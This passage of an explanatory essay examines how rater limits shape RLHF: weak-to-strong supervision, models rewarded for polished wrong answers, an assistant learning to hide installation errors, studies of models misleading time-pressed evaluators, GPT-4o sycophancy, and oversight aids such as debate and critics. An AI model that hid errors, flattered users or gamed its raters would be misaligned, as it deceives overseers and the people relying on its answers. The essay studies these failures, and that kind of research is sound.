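Small models make different mistakes from people. A strong language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may predict human errors far more easily than GPT-2's. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their results look too good. In preliminary experiments, learners generalised better when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate, but the confidence loss could still help when they were easy to imitate. They suggest checking the comparison by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise today's strongest models. Until someone runs a similar test, the PGRs above are better evidence about methods than about how much ability would survive human supervision.

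A second objection is that people can already solve the test tasks. Burns and colleagues reply that they need correct answers to measure progress, and that the point is to develop methods before anyone has to rely on them. They also kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of their experiments while choosing methods, to avoid tuning the methods to the test. Their reply gives a good reason to run the experiments, but it doesn't show that a method will keep working where nobody can score it. EleutherAI points out that results varied so much between tasks and model sizes that someone would still have to verify each new case, using a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision.

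The third objection is that the strong model may only be recalling what people wrote, since its pretraining text includes forums and textbooks that discuss the kinds of question in these tests. It could not learn an ability that no person has ever had this way. Burns and colleagues reply with an image experiment in which AlexNet, a much older image classifier, supervised DINO, a strong model that had learned from pictures without any labels or text. The PGR was between about 0.4 and 0.6, so weak labels can bring out knowledge that the learner never saw anyone express.

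That answers the objection only in part, because people still recognise the categories easily. A Go program trained only by playing itself, as AlphaGo Zero was, would be a harder test. Amateurs could label positions by who they thought was winning, and researchers could use those labels to train the program to report which side it judges to be ahead. Before that training, the program would have seen no human opinions about Go. The labels would contain real human mistakes, and strong play from each position would show whether the amateurs or the program had judged it correctly.

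## What does a model learn from raters who cannot check its answers?

A model trained on ratings learns to give answers that raters approve of. If raters can tell right answers from wrong ones, being right is usually the best way to win approval. If they can't, the model can also win approval by making its wrong answers look better, and it gets the same reward either way.

### How approval and accuracy come apart

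Suppose a rater accepts 90% of correct answers, 30% of plainly wrong ones and 95% of polished wrong ones. The rater accepts polished wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones because the truth is sometimes awkward or surprising.

Suppose a rater approves 90% of correct answers, 30% of plainly wrong answers and 95% of polished wrong answers. A model that is right on 60% of questions and plainly wrong on the rest gets an approval rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. If it learns to polish its wrong answers, its approval rate rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 92%, which is higher than the 90% it would get by answering every question correctly. The model is still right only 60% of the time, and the rater now misjudges 44% of answers instead of 18%, although only the answers have changed.

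In this example, a model that always gave polished wrong answers would get the most approval. Training may not produce such a model, because switching from a correct answer to a polished wrong one gains only 5 points. Switching from a plainly wrong answer gains 60 points for a correct answer and 65 for a polished wrong one. What the model learns therefore depends largely on which answers it can already produce.

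This is easy to calculate with the penalty from the Reddit summary study, which keeps a policy close to its starting point. The reward here is the chance of acceptance, and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.05, as in that study. The policy with the highest penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / β), scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

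| | Correct | Polished but wrong | Plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier question, before training | 59% | 1% | 40% |
| Easier question, after training | 96% | 4% | Almost 0% |
| Harder question, before training | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Harder question, after training | 4% | 96% | Almost 0% |

With the same rater and the same penalty, training makes the model accurate on the easier question and misleading on the harder one.

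A more capable model knows more of the right answers, but it may also be better at writing convincing wrong ones. If 30% of its initial answers to the easier question had been polished but wrong, training would have lowered its accuracy from 59% to 42%.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a sensible rater can reward the wrong behaviour if they see only part of what the model did. An AI assistant may run dozens of commands or read web pages that the user never looks at. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF teaches in this situation.

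They assume that raters form a belief about what probably happened, based on what they can see, and tend to prefer the attempt with the higher expected reward. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the raters had seen everything, so it optimises how good the model's behaviour looks. If J is a policy's true average reward, the reward it appears to earn is

J(apparent) = J + overestimate − underestimate,

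where the last two terms are the average amounts by which raters overrate and underrate what it does.

Now suppose that RLHF settles on a policy that looks better than the best one but earns less true reward. The equation allows this only if raters overestimate that policy more than the best one, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues give the two cases names:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy looks better because raters overestimate it more.
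- *Overjustification* means that the policy gives up true reward to stop raters from underestimating it.

They proved that if the same events always look the same to the rater, at least one of these must occur whenever RLHF prefers the wrong policy in this way.

In the first example, an assistant installs software while the rater reads a log, and the assistant can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 6, a failed one −4, a failed one with hidden errors −5, and not trying 0. If installation succeeds half the time, trying without hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 on average, and trying with errors hidden is worth 0.5.

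An empty log could mean either a hidden failure or no attempt. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, an empty log looks worth 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Hiding errors then looks worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 2.75, so the assistant learns to hide them. The incentive would disappear only if the rater thought an empty log was more than 80% likely to mean a hidden failure.

Suspicious raters instead teach the assistant to report too much of its work. In the second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the assistant can turn on a long log that the rater finds annoying. If the rater assumes that silence means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce the log every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

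### Allowing for what the rater could not see

If the designers know what raters believe when they see each log, they can account for those beliefs when interpreting the ratings. Lang and colleagues worked out when this is enough. Ratings reveal only how much reward the rater expects after each possible observation. If two reward functions lead to the same expectations, they produce the same ratings, and the designers cannot tell them apart however many ratings they collect.

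If the reward functions that fit the ratings equally well differ only by a constant added to the reward of every attempt, the ratings contain enough information to find the best policy. Small mistakes about the raters' beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

The example with the long log meets this condition, but the one with hidden errors does not. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two cases. A reward function that places a huge value on succeeding with errors suppressed would fit the ratings perfectly, and an assistant trained on it would keep hiding errors.

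The researchers used a simulated rater to test two versions of each example, four cases in all. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a variant of RLHF that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three cases. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings were ambiguous in that case too.

Applying this to real people would be much harder, because raters' beliefs differ and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated system. Lang and colleagues suggest supplementing cheap ratings with some expensive ones from people who have seen everything that happened. They also suggest letting raters question the model about what happened, but this would require a way to get honest answers from it.

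### An experiment with evaluators short of time

Someone with three minutes to check an answer against a long story will miss much of the evidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF changes answers that people must judge under such time limits.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, the evaluators judged answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF,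 without knowing which version had written them.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one with a general reward model fitted to people's choices between chatbot answers and the other with a reward model fitted to human verdicts on arguments of this kind. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests.

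| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

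True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong does not explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

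Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Models trained on true correctness instead became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

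### Did the model have a chance to be right?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later raised serious criticisms of the training set-up. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the story, so they could not tell whether an answer was correct. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly.

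The critics repeated the training with the general reward model but gave both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

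The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check long documents either. They also said that companies with less computing power commonly cut off long texts. The critics object that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented its training as standard practice.

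The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The original model rarely had access to the right answer, so it could improve its ratings only by sounding better, as with the harder question in the table above. The critics' model could find the answer, as with the easier question, and it became more accurate.

The human results still matter because the evaluators had the full passage and yet accepted most of the wrong answers. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific experiments or the programming experiments, though they found that about 30% of the programming problems had been cut short. Their model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether training made those wrong answers more convincing.

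*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. These measures cover style and honesty, so they do not show how many of its answers were wrong.

### A score that keeps rising while quality falls

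Researchers had already studied a related problem, *over-optimisation*, in which a policy exploits mistakes in the reward model. It appeared in the Atari and Reddit summary experiments, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it systematically.

The researchers needed more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the rater and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised language models against them. The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the 6-billion-parameter model's scores rose at first and then fell.

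For a method that writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, the true score closely followed the formula

R = d · (α − β · d), with d² = log n − (n − 1) / n.

d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, α sets the initial gain, and β sets the damage from going too far. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of 10 answers has a true score of about 0.90. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000 answers. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then checked that it still held at 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the last d.

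Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one, which is mildly reassuring about learners that become more capable. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and they warn that their results may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

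Leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons. It is still unclear how many comparisons are enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

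### More ratings cure only one kind of error

In the study by Gao and colleagues, the simulated rater was right by definition, so more labels brought the reward model closer to the truth. When the raters are people, more labels bring it closer to what they say, which may be wrong. Gao and colleagues list this difference as the main limitation of their work, since people may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

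Suppose a rater accepts 90% of correct answers and 95% of polished wrong ones, and the reward model estimates these rates from 100 verdicts on each kind of answer. The correct answers will have the higher acceptance rate by chance about 7% of the time. With 10,000 verdicts on each, that will almost never happen, so in this case more data makes the reward model more likely to favor the polished wrong answers.

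The two errors also look different to someone watching the training:

| | Reward model's score | Approval from new raters | Accuracy | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model error | Rises | Eventually falls | Eventually falls | More ratings, especially of recent answers |
| Rater error | Rises | Rises | Stays flat or falls | Raters who can check more, or a measure that does not depend on them |

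In the Atari games, raters caught the first problem by judging the learner's latest clips. New raters can't catch the second if they make the same mistakes as the old ones. AI critics and debates between models are meant to reduce rater error by helping people check answers.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

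The update had added a reward based on whether ChatGPT users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes that this change and others, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

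OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was not an independent check, because people who give a thumbs-up to agreement are also likely to prefer an agreeable model in a trial.

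This is good evidence that approval can mislead a company about a real product, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up data caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the new reward. Chandna and colleagues note that training on feedback from users differs in an important way from training on the judgements of hired raters. Users have a personal stake in the answer, so someone who quit a job has more reason than a hired rater to enjoy hearing that the decision was right. Users also rate the advice before they know how it will turn out.

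Hired raters can still prefer agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this preference could spread. If raters tend to favour answers that accept a question's premise, the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, and optimisation then makes agreement more common, even when the premise is false.

Sycophancy persists. In a 2026 study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The figures don't show how much of this came from ratings, but a rater would find it especially hard to say what the right answer was in these areas.

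### Can people tell when a persuasive model is wrong?

Recent models can persuade people better than expert humans can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the conversations were about British policy, and participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

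The models changed people's views by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and prepared in advance, and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A model limited to roughly human length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

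People could hardly tell when the claims were false, which is the most worrying result for ratings. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A rater who relies on the same impressions could reward a long, dense answer whether or not it was true.

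The study does not show that this happens during training. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, whereas a model in training is usually instructed to help. The participants gave their opinions on policy, and nobody asked them to check facts or paid them to find errors, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues did. A rater comparing two answers may also notice a false claim because the other answer contradicts it.

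The models' persuasive effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. Raters usually give their verdict right after reading an answer, when its influence on them is probably strongest. Researchers could test whether this timing matters by asking people to rate the same answers again after a few days and comparing both sets of ratings with the facts. If the later ratings were more accurate, waiting would be an easy way to improve ratings, but it would not help if people had merely forgotten the answers.

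## Have raters already fallen behind, and does helping them work?

In some professional fields, language models now write answers that experts often prefer to other experts' work and find hard to improve. Experts in these fields have fallen behind at writing answers, but not necessarily at judging them. Raters without specialist training miss faults that specialists notice. Researchers have tried to help raters with advice from models, written criticism and staged debates. Whether the help works depends on how good the model already is and how much the rater can check.

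### Physicians who edited a model's answers

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, tested expert corrections to language models' answers. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria, which the language model GPT-4.1 uses to score the answers.

OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers, some unaided and some by editing a model's answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the unaided physicians scored lowest, while those who edited answers from September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, editing no longer gave physicians an advantage, and unedited answers from OpenAI's newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored theirs. National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) also reports that physicians could improve the older models' answers but, without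 AI, wrote weaker answers than the most advanced models.

Editing can stop helping even if the editors are as skilled as before. Suppose a reviewer fixes half of a model's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. If the model gets 60 of 100 questions right, the reviewer fixes 20 and spoils 6, leaving 74 right. If the model gets 90 right, the same reviewer fixes 5 and spoils 9, leaving 86. Editing helps only if

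(1 − a) · h > a · f,

where a is the model's accuracy, h is the share of wrong answers the reviewer fixes and f is the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. This reviewer helps until the model is right about 83% of the time, and does harm after that.

The HealthBench result has some weaknesses as evidence about medicine. OpenAI notes that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. GPT-4.1 scored its own answers as well as everyone else's, although its scores agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with each other. A long list of criteria may favour long answers, because they have room to satisfy more of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports length-adjusted scores on a later test, HealthBench Professional.

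The doctors helped set the standard that the models met. Like the robot teachers in the RLIF experiments, they could help define good performance that they could not produce themselves.

### Experts grading other experts' work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these, other experts in the same occupation compared finished pieces of work without being told who had made them. Some may have guessed, since the models had recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

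The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. A 2026 update to *GDPval* puts the top model at roughly 74%. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, but did not specify whether experts or a program did the grading. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported results on a related test, GDPval-AA, as Elo ratings, which rank models against each other and so do not show how often a model beats a professional.

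The expert graders in the original study agreed with each other 71% of the time. If one piece of work was always truly better and graders made independent mistakes, each grader would have to be right about 82% of the time to produce that figure, because 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71. A model that was better than the expert every time would then win only about 82% of comparisons. GPT-5.5's score is already higher, which is possible because it includes ties and because graders probably agree more when one piece is clearly better. With human experts as the standard of comparison, the test has little room left to show further improvement. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the win rate as having no upper limit because stronger models could replace the experts as that standard.

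Experts disagreed about some of GPT-5's losses. When the researchers asked other experts to review GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, the reviewers preferred the model's version in about 23% of their ratings. They judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including roughly 3% in which they judged it catastrophic. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

Judging the work was also expensive. The tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes, and a grader's first assessment of a task took 109. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what would happen if a professional asked a model for a draft, reviewed it and redid the task if the draft was not good enough. With GPT-5, whose win rate was 39%, this would take about

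5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

where the 5 minutes are the model's own working time. That saves 11%. With a win rate of 84.9%, the total would fall to about 175 minutes, and reviewing would take up more than 60% of it. A busy professional would then have a strong incentive to review less carefully. The estimate also assumes that the reviewer always recognises a bad draft, and leaves out the cost of serious mistakes.

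Some researchers have replaced the human graders with models to save money. The automated grader built for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a Gemini model to compare work on GDPval tasks with the experts' versions, and found that three model judges agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of comparisons. Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, because they may share a bias toward certain styles.

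### What lay raters miss

People often rate chatbot answers in fields where they have no training. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared how lay raters and clinically trained raters judged emotional support from a language model. The model, GPT-5.6 Luna, replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: without special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist.

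The researchers looked for replies that *endorsed* the writer's view of events by agreeing about what had caused the problem or who was to blame. If someone writes that a colleague ignored them out of spite, for example, a reply can comfort them without agreeing that the colleague was spiteful. The model endorsed the writer's view more and offered fewer alternative interpretations when it wrote as a friend, and did the opposite when it wrote as a therapist.

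Lay raters found the different styles similarly helpful and desirable. By majority vote, they spotted only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified, and wrongly flagged 14% of the replies without one. If 30% of replies contained an endorsement, about a third of those the lay raters flagged would not contain one. A reward model trained on their overall preferences would get little signal to favour the therapist's style. Two language models that judged the same replies agreed substantially with the clinical raters.

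The study covered only the first reply to each post and did not measure whether endorsements harmed anyone. It shows that lay raters miss something clinicians recognise, but not how much this matters to the people asking for help.

Recruiting people who call themselves experts may not solve the problem. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators judged whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Online workers who reported expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not and 80.8% for local students. The paper attributes this to the recruitment site not making clear that "expertise in English language" meant training in linguistics.

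Models can also be closer to expert opinion than hired raters are. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) asked 165 online workers in the United States to classify texts from published research. The workers consistently agreed with the original human coders less than language models did. The models agreed more with the coders on tasks where the coders agreed more with each other, so the models had trouble with the same kinds of task as people did.

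### A non-expert, a model and an expert

Methods for helping people judge AI systems are often called *scalable oversight*. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* says they aim to make a model's outputs easier for people to evaluate, or to provide a training signal that the model cannot easily exploit.

*Sandwiching* is a way to test such methods using a model that is more capable than a non-expert but less capable than an expert, at least at judging the task. The non-expert supervises the model using the method, and the expert steps in only at the end, to check the result. The closer the result comes to what expert supervision would achieve, the better the method works. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this set-up to software planning. A user who cannot fully specify what they want works with a model on a document listing a program's requirements, and an evaluator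 judges how well the document reflects the user's intentions.

In an encouraging early experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could consult an unreliable model did better on exam questions and questions about long passages than either the model alone or people without it.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) looked for the same advantage in areas where participants were unlikely to know anything the model did not. Across two studies, the added forms of help gave no overall advantage and did no better than just letting people talk to the model. The paper concludes that it is difficult to get a person and a highly accurate model to outperform the model alone.

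The reviewer who edited a model's answers in the earlier example had the same difficulty. So a sandwiching result from an older model may not hold for its successor, even with the same people and method.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for existing beliefs, makes this worse. A rater with a wrong hunch may ask the model for reasons to believe it, and a helpful model can usually supply some. The rater then feels better informed but is no more likely to be right.

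### Critics that point out mistakes

A rater may overlook a bug in a program but recognise it once someone points to the line. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write critiques that point out such bugs. To create examples with known mistakes, they had contractors insert bugs into programs and describe each one.

On programs with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred the critic model's comments to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic caught more bugs than the reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

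A critic that reports bugs that don't exist does more damage when the model under review is usually right. Suppose a critic helps the reviewer fix 70% of wrong answers instead of 50%, but its false alarms lead the reviewer to spoil 20% of right answers instead of 10%. The critic then improves overall accuracy only if more than a third of the model's answers were wrong to begin with.

| Right answers out of 100 | Model alone | With a reviewer | With a reviewer and a critic |
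|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60 | 74 | 76 |
| Stronger model | 90 | 86 | 79 |

The critic finds more mistakes in both cases but lowers the final score for the stronger model. To show whether a critic helps, a trial therefore has to count both the mistakes it catches and the correct answers that people reject because of it.

A further drawback of using the same model as both author and critic is that if it makes a mistake because it misunderstands something, it may miss the mistake for the same reason. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) note in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that self-correction can help when a model receives outside feedback, but can fail or do harm when the model grades itself. A different model might catch a mistake that the author misses, and weak models' comments did help to train a stronger one in the experiments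 on weak critics.

### Debates before a weaker judge

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find every flaw alone.

Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without help. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Persuasion may be less dangerous in debate than in the one-sided conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, because an equally persuasive opponent replies to misleading arguments.

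The judges had a lot to gain, since they knew only what the debaters told them about the story. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. Debate consistently beat *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, debate also beat letting the judge answer directly. When the judge had the same information, as in mathematics problems, the results of that comparison were mixed.

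The evidence that debate helps is therefore strongest when the judge can't see some of the relevant information, and much weaker when the rater can see everything but doesn't understand it.

Debate can fail when an argument is so long that neither debater can find the faulty step. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show why, so the judge may accept it. The LessWrong page lists a June 2025 design, *prover-estimator debate*, that addresses this problem. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to refute it. The design is supported by mathematical proofs, not trials with human judges.

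### Dividing the work among specialists

Sometimes no single expert can judge a whole answer, but several can each rule out some possibilities. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient's symptoms don't come from the heart without knowing what causes them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses judgments like this, called *complementary labels*, which identify a wrong answer instead of the right one.

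These labels can still measure a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones, with each equally likely to be ruled out. When a model answers wrongly, it will choose the ruled-out answer about a third of the time. If it chooses the ruled-out answer on 10% of questions, it must be wrong on about 30% and right on about 70%.

The method needs more labels, because each one contains less information. In this example, estimating accuracy equally well would take about four times as many complementary labels as ordinary ones. The paper suggests combining plentiful complementary labels with a few ordinary ones. The estimate will still be wrong if the specialists share a mistake, such as dismissing the correct diagnosis because it is rare.

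### Replacing the rater with an outside check

A program can sometimes check whether an answer is right, so that nobody has to judge it. Software tests run the code and compare its results with the correct ones. In mathematics, a person or a model can translate a theorem and its proof into a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules.

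OpenAI reports that a version of GPT-5.5 found a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before some kind of order is guaranteed to appear in it. Lean later verified the proof, so mathematicians can trust the result without following every step.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include machine-checked proofs, but the company said that results without them could contain errors. At a week per manuscript, one mathematician would need almost 14 years to check them all. The machine-checked proofs save most of that effort, but people still need to read the other manuscripts.

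An outside check still depends on human judgement, because people have to decide what to check. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If a definition accidentally describes something that cannot exist, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about all such things. Software tests can also miss important cases, and a model that learns from them may write programs that pass without working properly.

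| Task | Outside check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | Run it on hidden tests | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Proving a theorem | Check a formal proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Changing a customer's booking | Compare the final database with the correct one | What the correct result would be |
| Emotional support or a business report | None that settles overall quality | Most of the answer |

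Even where a check exists, it may be impractical. Quinn and colleagues point out that a company cannot issue a real refund to test whether an AI agent handled a request correctly. Other checks take too long, such as waiting years to see whether advice works. Many GDPval tasks also lack a complete check, because their graders also considered structure, style and relevance. A program can confirm that the sums in a report add up, but not that the report answers the client's question.

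### What written criteria add

When no outside check exists, experts can write down what a good answer should contain. This list of criteria is called a *rubric*, and HealthBench uses rubrics for all its conversations. A rubric breaks one difficult judgement into several easier ones. A rater who cannot assess a whole answer about chest pain may still be able to confirm that it tells the patient to call an ambulance. Once experts have written the criteria, other people or models can apply them to thousands of answers.

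A rubric can miss faults that its writers did not anticipate. If it awards points for mentioning a drug's side effects but doesn't penalise a wrong dose, a dangerous answer can score well. A model trained on the rubric will also learn to satisfy the criteria as written, much as it would learn to exploit a reward model.

Quinn and colleagues tried to improve rubrics using tasks with known outcomes. A small language model read records of AI agents handling customer-service requests and judged whether they had succeeded. The researchers repeatedly revised the model's rubric to make its verdicts match the real outcomes, then tested the rubric on new tasks with the outcomes hidden. They worried most about *false passes*, in which the model accepts a failed attempt, often because the agent describes it fluently.

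The judge accepted 17.3% of failed attempts with a generic rubric and 11.5% with the revised one. That is a reduction of about a third, though the paper describes it as roughly half. The difference came from three attempts, all of which favoured the revised rubric. If neither rubric were better, three such cases would all favour the same rubric a quarter of the time, so the result could easily be chance.

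The approach is still a sensible way to use a small number of outside checks. A company could pay to determine the true outcomes of a few hundred attempts, revise its rubric until the scores matched those outcomes, and then use the rubric where checking is too expensive. The company would have to repeat this as its agents changed, because a rubric that catches one model's failures may miss the next model's.

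### Better judgement or more confidence?

Help usually gives raters more to read and more reasons for their verdict, so it is likely to make them more confident whether or not they judge better. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. It also calls overreliance a central failure of human review and warns that required oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

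To distinguish the two effects, researchers need to measure separately how often raters accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Imagine two forms of help, tested with a model that is right 60% of the time:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| Help that improves judgement | 85% | 30% | 79% |
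| Help that adds only confidence | 95% | 65% | 71% |

In the third row, the help makes raters more trusting, so they accept 15 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers. They reach the correct verdict more often only because most answers in the test are right.

This matters even more if the ratings are used for training. Without help, raters are 30 percentage points more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one. Help that only makes them more confident leaves that gap unchanged, while help that improves their judgement widens it to 55 points and so gives the model a stronger incentive to be right.

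A trial of any aid should therefore include many wrong answers and compare the aided raters with the model's advice alone. Some of those answers should come from a model already trained on ratings from people using the aid, because training can make wrong answers more convincing, as it did in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues.
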